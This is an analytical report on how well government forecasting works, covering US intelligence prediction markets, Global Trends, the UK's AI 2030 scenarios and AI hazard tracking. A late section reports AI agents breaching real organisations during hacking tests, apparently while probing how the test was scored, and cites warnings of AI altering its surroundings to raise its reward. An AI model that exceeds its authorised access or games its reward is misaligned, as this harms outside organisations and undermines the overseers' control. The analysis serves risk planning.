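American intelligence agencies had a system for scoring forecasts for a decade but barely used its results. In 2010 they launched a prediction market on their classified network. Analysts used points to trade contracts that paid out if an event happened, so a price of 60 points for a contract that paid 100 implied a 60 percent chance. According to Samotin and colleagues, about 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts. Yet one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited the results.

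The NIC took responsibility for the market at first, then handed it back to IARPA, which had helped create it. IARPA decided that running a finished system was not its job, and funding ended in 2020.

IARPA had also paid university teams to compete at forecasting. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), by Tetlock and his colleagues, reports on more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made about 199 events over two years. The best forecasters remained accurate over time, and training and teamwork improved accuracy. The agencies circulated the winning team's training course, but none of the officials whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to include such forecasts in finished reports.

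Of the 25 people interviewed, 60 percent blamed bureaucratic politics, 56 percent a lack of interest and 48 percent ignorance of the tools. Only 8 percent said the tools were hard to use. One thought middle managers feared that numbers would "create a system of accountability". Another complained that the tools were meant to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Most interviewees had some connection with forecasting projects, so they may have been more sympathetic to the tools than their colleagues were.

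The agencies also had a better reason to hesitate, because the main evidence that the market beat ordinary reports was disputed. It came from a 2018 study in which Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner asked five analysts to read intelligence reports and estimate the probabilities the reports implied. These estimates had an average Brier score of 0.252, worse than the market's 0.188. But Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, pointed out that the five analysts had first given their own forecasts, which scored 0.194, about as well as the market. Their own views may have influenced how they read the reports. Mandel supports tracking accuracy in general, and he proposed a fairer trial in which analysts and the market answer the same questions.

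The resistance is partly cultural. Lehner and colleagues found that many intelligence officers preferred to evaluate analysis by critical review instead of measurement. The NIC reviewed *Global Trends* in the same way, so it could report impressions but not a score. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that the agencies' rules of good practice came from the ideas of prominent insiders and have had little scientific testing.

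Many interviewees thought a senior official who wanted the forecasts could overcome much of the resistance. Sixty percent supported requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement, though others warned that analysts would treat this as a formality. In a 2021 white paper, *Keeping Score*, Michael Horowitz and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania also argued for scored government forecasting.

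### What *Global Trends* could borrow

The NIC could make its long-range forecasts easier to test by splitting each large claim into smaller questions with earlier dates. In 2004 it described Moscow reasserting control over former Soviet states by 2020 as "improbable". It could also have asked whether, by 2009, Russian troops would fight in a neighbouring country against the wishes of that country's government, or whether Russia would recognise a breakaway region as independent. Both happened in Georgia in August 2008.

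If "improbable" meant 20 to 45 percent, as it does on the agencies' later scale, and the risk was constant over the 16 years, the chance in any five-year period was only about 7 to 17 percent. The war in Georgia, more than five years before Russia seized Crimea, would have been a reason to raise the estimate.

This works only if forecasters return to the same question. The NIC instead moved to a new target year with each edition, so it replaced its picture of 2020 with one of 2025 and never formally revised the earlier one. In IARPA's tournament, people who updated their forecasts more often tended to be more accurate. A short yearly supplement could give each question's current and previous probabilities and the reason for any change.

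Asking forecasters about several time horizons would also expose inconsistent estimates. A risk of 20 percent in every five-year period adds up to 36 percent over ten years and 67 percent over 25. In Tetlock's long-range study, most forecasters who saw a risk of 10 percent or more in the first five years raised their estimates too little for the longer periods.

When splitting questions, analysts may choose events that are easy to count over those that matter. They can reduce this risk by starting with a decision a President might face and asking which early events would change it. The NIC's five-year regional forecasts of 2017 were a start, but they lacked the probabilities needed to calculate a Brier score.

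## What can government foresight deliver for AI hazards?

Government analysts can name the main hazards from artificial intelligence (AI) years ahead and can usually tell which ones are growing. They can also forecast how capable AI systems will be several months from now, if they keep correcting their estimates. They have had little success estimating how much harm will follow, and nobody has shown that they can predict when a disaster will happen. Official work on AI since 2023 has much the same strengths and weaknesses as *Global Trends*, but it has gone out of date sooner.

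### Five things a forecast can do

Forecasters can name a kind of harm, judge whether the risk is rising, estimate its size and speed, give a date or trigger, or trace the knock-on effects. The National Intelligence Council (NIC) was best at naming harms. It warned repeatedly of a new pandemic, and in 2021 it listed runaway AI among threats to life worldwide. But naming a hazard is easy, because an analyst can always add another.

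The NIC was fairly good at predicting the direction of change but much weaker on its size and speed. Of the 15 geopolitical claims that readers can now check, 11 were correct or at least right about the direction, but six of those 11 got the size or speed wrong. The NIC's growth and energy figures were mostly too high.

The Global Trends reports seldom gave dates. The date that came closest to a real event was in a fictional scenario, which described a pandemic in 2023. *Foresight Myths, Debunked*, from the Berlin research institute GPPi, accepts that analysts could hardly have predicted the exact timing of the September 11 attacks or the fall of the Berlin Wall. But it argues that they can watch for warning signs, such as the economic hardship and repression that preceded both the East German revolution and the Arab Spring. Such signs are often more useful to planners than dates.

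The NIC predicted knock-on effects well when the first step was already visible, as with North Korea's missiles, and badly when it was not.

The table rates four AI hazards on each of the five tasks. The ratings are judgements about what a government forecaster could deliver in late 2026 using public evidence.

| Hazard | Naming | Direction | Size and speed | Date or trigger | Knock-on effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
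| AI-assisted cyberattack | Good: officials have named it since 2023 | Fair: attackers gain, but AI also helps defenders find flaws | Fair for capability up to a year ahead; poor for damage, which depends on defences | Poor for a major attack; fair for triggers, such as a model that can complete a whole intrusion | Fair: past attacks on hospitals show what fails next |
| AI help with biological weapons | Good: specialists have warned of it for years | Fair: models know more, but attackers may still lack laboratory skill | Poor: few trials involve real laboratory work | Poor: attacks are too rare to give a rate | Fair: COVID-19 showed what a pandemic does, though a weapon could be deadlier |
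| AI agents acting outside their authorised scope | Good: British officials described it in 2023 | Fair: more access means more chances to go wrong, but safeguards may improve | Poor: companies hold most of the records | Poor for dates; fair for triggers, such as tests with a route to the internet | Poor: there are few cases to learn from |
| Loss of work | Good: the NIC warned of it in 2017 | Fair: AI takes over tasks, but total employment could rise or fall | Fair: statistics are frequent, but AI's share of any change is hard to isolate | Poor: the change is gradual, with no single trigger | Poor: nobody knows how far lower wages would cut spending |

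*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), reports that about 70 percent of British jobs are "exposed" to AI, meaning that their tasks overlap with what AI can do. This figure indicates the direction of change, though readers can easily mistake it for an estimate of job losses. Only about one British firm in four uses AI, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees do.

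### Britain's 2023 scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) first wrote scenarios of AI in 2030 for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. According to GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), officials, helped by more than 70 experts, chose five uncertainties: how capable AI would be, who would control it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how far countries would cooperate. Two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 combinations. Officials removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the final five.

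GO-Science gave its scenarios no probabilities, so we can test them as we did the NIC's, by checking whether events have stayed within their range. So far they have, but near the most ambitious end. In "AI Disappoints", the least ambitious scenario, systems in 2030 still struggle with complex reasoning and high-quality video. By 2026, companies were selling systems that could do both. In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", the most ambitious scenario, a company claims just before 2030 to have built a system that can work on one task for days or weeks.

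GO-Science also described "key turning points in 2025" that would lead to each scenario. These have a date, so they are easier to grade. The table covers the four scenarios in which AI causes serious disruption.

| Scenario | Turning point in 2025 | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Conflict disrupts the supply of advanced chips | Chips were scarce because of demand, not war | Wrong |
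| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Open-source developers succeed with less computing power | The Chinese firm DeepSeek released a cheaply trained open model in January | Correct |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Hostile actors "can deploy" new open tools at once | No clear test | Not checkable |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Data-centre shortages push companies towards narrow AI | Companies spent far more and kept building general models | Wrong |
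| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Specialised products earn more than general ones | General products such as ChatGPT grew very fast | Wrong |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Lasting inflation leads firms to replace staff with AI | Inflation stayed above target and junior hiring slowed, but AI's part is unclear | Right direction, wrong size |
| AI "Wild West" | Criminals sell tools for phishing, built on open models | They did, and had since 2023 | Correct |
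| AI "Wild West" | New social and shopping platforms spread fakes and scams | OpenAI's video app Sora spread fakes, but no new shopping platform had a similar effect | Right direction, wrong size |
| AI "Wild West" | Authoritarian states' AI products sell worldwide on price | Chinese models did | Correct |
| Knife's Edge | A new architecture ends doubts about further progress | New training methods did, without a new architecture | Right direction, wrong size |
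| Knife's Edge | Firms that keep and assist their staff do better | No settled evidence | Not checkable |
| Knife's Edge | Competition speeds up development | It did | Correct |
| Knife's Edge | AI drives a major medical breakthrough | None on that scale | Wrong |

Four turning points were correct, three had the right direction, four were wrong and two cannot be checked. These counts don't give a hit rate, because the scenarios contradict each other and GO-Science never expected them all to come true. "Wild West" described 2025 best overall, but it assumed that AI would be only moderately capable, and "Knife's Edge" was more accurate on that point. GO-Science had correctly said that the real future would mix elements of the scenarios, but this did not help a minister decide how much of each to prepare for.

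Outside the scenarios, GO-Science forecast that the most capable models would keep improving, that a few companies would stay at or near the front, and that AI would make existing harms such as disinformation worse. All three forecasts have held so far, though anyone who assumed that the trends of 2023 would continue would have made them too.

In October 2023 GO-Science published a paper that included a range of possible scenarios for 2030, but it did not publish the full scenarios report until April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released its model.

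### What GO-Science changed in 2026

In June 2026 GO-Science rewrote its scenarios and listed the changes, which the NIC never did as systematically. It cut the capability score of the "Wild West" scenario from 3 to 1 out of 5, because the progress it had imagined in 2023 now counted as a slowdown. Even in the slowest of the new scenarios, AI systems outperform experts in software engineering and cybersecurity by 2030 and write nearly all code. GO-Science found that it had underestimated the pace of change, as the NIC's reviewers found in 2012 that the NIC had.

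It still declined to say how likely each scenario was, arguing that uncertainty, unlike risk, "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". But its own revisions suggest that data can help resolve uncertainty, because it dropped the lower part of its range after three years of data. A forecaster using probabilities would have made the same correction in smaller steps. *The rise of the futurists*, a study of how policymakers imagine the effects of AI, is more balanced. It finds that considering what is possible instead of what is probable avoids some decision-making errors but is still open to many biases.

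### How fast is AI improving?

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives a similarly wide range. It says progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030. Almost any outcome would fit that range, so the report is unlikely to be proved wrong. Its practical value is as a warning against planning for only one of these possibilities.

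The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has made claims that are much easier to check. In late 2025 it estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI systems could complete was doubling about every eight months. It later revised its estimate to a faster rate, and in May 2026 it reported that the newest models were ahead of even the revised trend. A change in the doubling time matters within a year, because task length grows 2.8-fold in 12 months if it doubles every eight months, but eightfold if it doubles every four.

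These corrections are a sign that the system works, because the institute measured again within months and told the public. But both corrections were toward faster progress, and new data should lower an unbiased estimate about as often as raise it. Two corrections are too few to prove a bias, and progress may really have sped up, but anyone using the institute's latest trend should allow for a faster one.

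Official reports can be out of date even when they cite recent data. GO-Science wrote in June 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. But the same report, citing METR's measurements, said that the length of software tasks had risen from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or about 7.5 doublings in 23 months, which implies a doubling time of about three months. The starting date looks like a mistake, since GPT-4, the model that scored 4 minutes, came out in March 2023. With that date, the doubling time is still under five months.

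A seven-month doubling time would raise the 12-hour figure to about 106 hours by December 2027, or less than three working weeks. A four-month doubling time would raise it to about 540 hours, or more than three months of work. Both forecasts show an increase, but a company would need very different safeguards for each.

### The American threat assessment of 2026

Since *Global Trends* closed in 2025, the closest American equivalent has been the intelligence agencies' yearly threat assessment, which the NIC helps to prepare. The March 2026 edition looks mainly one year ahead. That horizon is sensible for AI because forecasters can learn from the result before the technology has changed completely.

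ODNI (2026) wrote in its section on AI that humans must keep control of the machines. It noted that armed forces had already used AI to help choose targets, and that AI could help design weapons, influence cyber operations and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. It called China the most capable competitor and said Beijing aims to displace the United States as the leader in AI by 2030.

Apart from China's aim, none of this has a date or a number. The agencies wrote that AI's impact on all industries "will increase during the coming years", which is almost certain to be true. In the same assessment, they were more precise about missiles, projecting that the number able to strike the United States would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. They could have made a similar projection for AI, such as the length of the hacking tasks that the best model could complete by March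 2027.

Reviewers noticed other gaps. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) pointed out that the assessment skips disinformation. A commentary in The National Interest (2026) praised its analysis of cyber threats but criticized it for hedging on the most pressing ones, including specific cyber operations under way. ODNI offers policymakers further information in a classified setting, which may be more definite, but the public and most companies have only the unclassified text.

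### Which warnings named the incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' computer systems while companies were testing the agents' hacking skills. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

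The NIC's two words about runaway AI in 2021 would not have helped anyone prepare for this. GO-Science came much closer in 2023, when it described the mechanism well in "Unpredictable Advanced AI". There, agents pursue their goals at the expense of everything else, and some end up "hijacking data and compute resources to aid goal completion".

But in the scenario, open-source developers build the agents in the late 2020s, while the large companies' products stay fairly well controlled. The actual agents belonged to two of the leading companies, and the incidents came earlier. A regulator who relied on the scenario would have watched for powerful open models and paid less attention to tests inside the companies.

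The American assessment had a similar gap. ODNI advised careful engineering before broad deployment to reduce the risk of AI autonomy, and gave military and intelligence uses as examples. The agents caused harm during testing, before that advice would have applied.

The best warning came less than a month before the Hugging Face attack. In June 2026 GO-Science noted that AI systems had tried to alter their surroundings to increase their reward, the signal that scores a system's performance during training. It added that AI operating outside human control could cause significant harm even without dramatic improvements in capability. It did not mention hacking tests as a likely setting for this. A company could have acted the same day on a warning to check whether agents in a hacking test can reach the internet.

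In these warnings, as in *Global Trends*, officials named the hazard well in advance and described how it might work, but missed the setting and the date.

### Does the record of *Global Trends* apply to AI?

One reason to doubt that government foresight can anticipate AI hazards is the speed of change. In the four years between editions of *Global Trends*, a quantity that doubles every four months doubles 12 times and ends up about 4,000 times as large. Population, which the NIC forecast best, grows by about 4 percent in four years.

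AI also differs from most of the NIC's subjects because companies hold the key facts, whereas anyone can look up a country's birth rate. When GO-Science published its scenarios in June 2026, Anthropic's models had already breached outside organisations, but the public did not learn of it until late July. Officials can also misread what companies publish. GO-Science wrote that AI systems had crossed "critical thresholds" in 2025, citing an announcement in which Anthropic said it was adding stronger safeguards as a precaution and had not determined whether its model had crossed the threshold.

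The third difficulty is the lack of base rates. The NIC could have estimated the chance of a pandemic from a century of outbreaks. No AI-assisted biological attack with mass casualties is known to have occurred in the almost four years since ChatGPT came out, but that is compatible with a high risk as well as a very low one. If such attacks happened at random about once every 16 months, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing none in four years.

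Researchers have only recently begun to measure AI's capabilities several times a year. In October 2023 GO-Science wrote that universally agreed measures of particularly dangerous characteristics did not yet exist. By 2026 METR and the AI Security Institute were publishing trends that a forecaster could try to predict. The NIC had to wait at least 13 years to see whether an edition was right, whereas someone forecasting next quarter's test results could have a dozen forecasts scored within three years. Canadian intelligence analysts were very accurate over horizons of up to a year, which suggests that officials could do this well.

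The advantage has limits, because a capable model does not necessarily cause harm. GO-Science cautions that success on METR's software tasks does not imply equal autonomy in the real world. Even if a model can break into a hospital's network, no one may ask it to, and a hospital with good backups may recover in a day. METR also already regards its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, so forecasters may lack a reliable measure just as AI systems become capable of doing serious damage on their own.

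Which side is right depends on what is being forecast. Because AI capabilities are measured frequently, it is reasonable to expect better forecasts of them over the next few months than the NIC's record would suggest. Frequent measurement does little to help predict the date or size of a rare disaster. For that task, the NIC's record is, if anything, too optimistic a guide to AI, because the NIC could at least learn from past pandemics and wars.

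### Choosing which hazards to track

Companies that develop the most capable AI models already have to make choices of this kind if they sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025. A signatory first lists possible systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. It must also consider four risks the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. It then writes scenarios for the risks it has identified.

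The open-ended list is worth the effort because foresight is best at naming risks. Loss of work, for example, is not among the four specified risks, so a company would have to add it. But people may list only what they already expect. Zalman (2019), in *Maximizing the Power of Strategic Foresight*, warns that quick scenario exercises tend to reinforce existing ideas. Her example is the internet's early designers, who did not see it as a security threat because they expected its users to be small groups of academics who trusted each other. A company could guard against this by asking outsiders to add risks before they see its own list.

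A long list of hazards is not enough to decide what to do first. Each hazard also needs an early sign that would change a decision. Zalman describes foresight as a cycle in which an organisation scans for early signs, updates its forecasts, assesses the likely impact and then decides. The Code allows for this approach, since it mentions forecasts of general trends as one source of evidence and asks companies to estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk. The table gives examples of questions that a company or regulator could put a probability on now.

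| Hazard | Question with a date | What to do if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted cyberattack | By June 2027, will the UK AI Security Institute report that hacking tasks are doubling in length in under four months? | Bring forward limits on who can use the model for hacking |
| AI help with biological weapons | By December 2027, will a randomised trial find that AI helps beginners succeed at real laboratory work? | Tighten safeguards and alert DNA suppliers |
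| Agents outside their authorised scope | By June 2027, will any company disclose another breach of an outside organisation by its agents? | Stop similar tests until someone independent has checked the barriers |
| Loss of work | By December 2027, will employment of young Americans in the most exposed jobs be 25 percent below that of their peers, up from 19 percent in 2026? | Expand retraining and income support |

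The last column matters as much as the dates. GPPi cites research which found that decision-makers are more likely to listen to warnings about war when they trust the person giving them and hear concrete options for prevention.

A company should also plan for AI to progress faster than the trend. Suppose it wants a safeguard ready before its models can complete tasks ten times as long as today's. It has about 27 months if task length doubles every eight months, but about 13 if task length doubles every four. Forecasters have underestimated AI often enough that the company should plan for the shorter deadline, unless the safeguard is very costly and quick to add later. The case for assuming the faster rate is weaker for job loss, because firms adopt AI more slowly than laboratories improve it.

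The Code does not require companies to publish how their forecasts turned out, and the other steps are much less useful without this one. A forecaster whose errors are equally likely in both directions has a 1 in 32 chance of underestimating progress five times in a row. A regulator who saw such a run would have good reason to ask for a new method, but could see it only if someone had kept the old forecasts.

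Companies whose forecasts are scored might choose easy questions, much as intelligence analysts in the 1950s filled their estimates with safe judgements. The EU's AI Office, which oversees the Code, could prevent this by asking every company the same questions and publishing the answers side by side. It could delay publication where an answer would help attackers. If a company had put the chance of a breach by its own agents at 2 percent and one then happened, it would have to explain its estimate.
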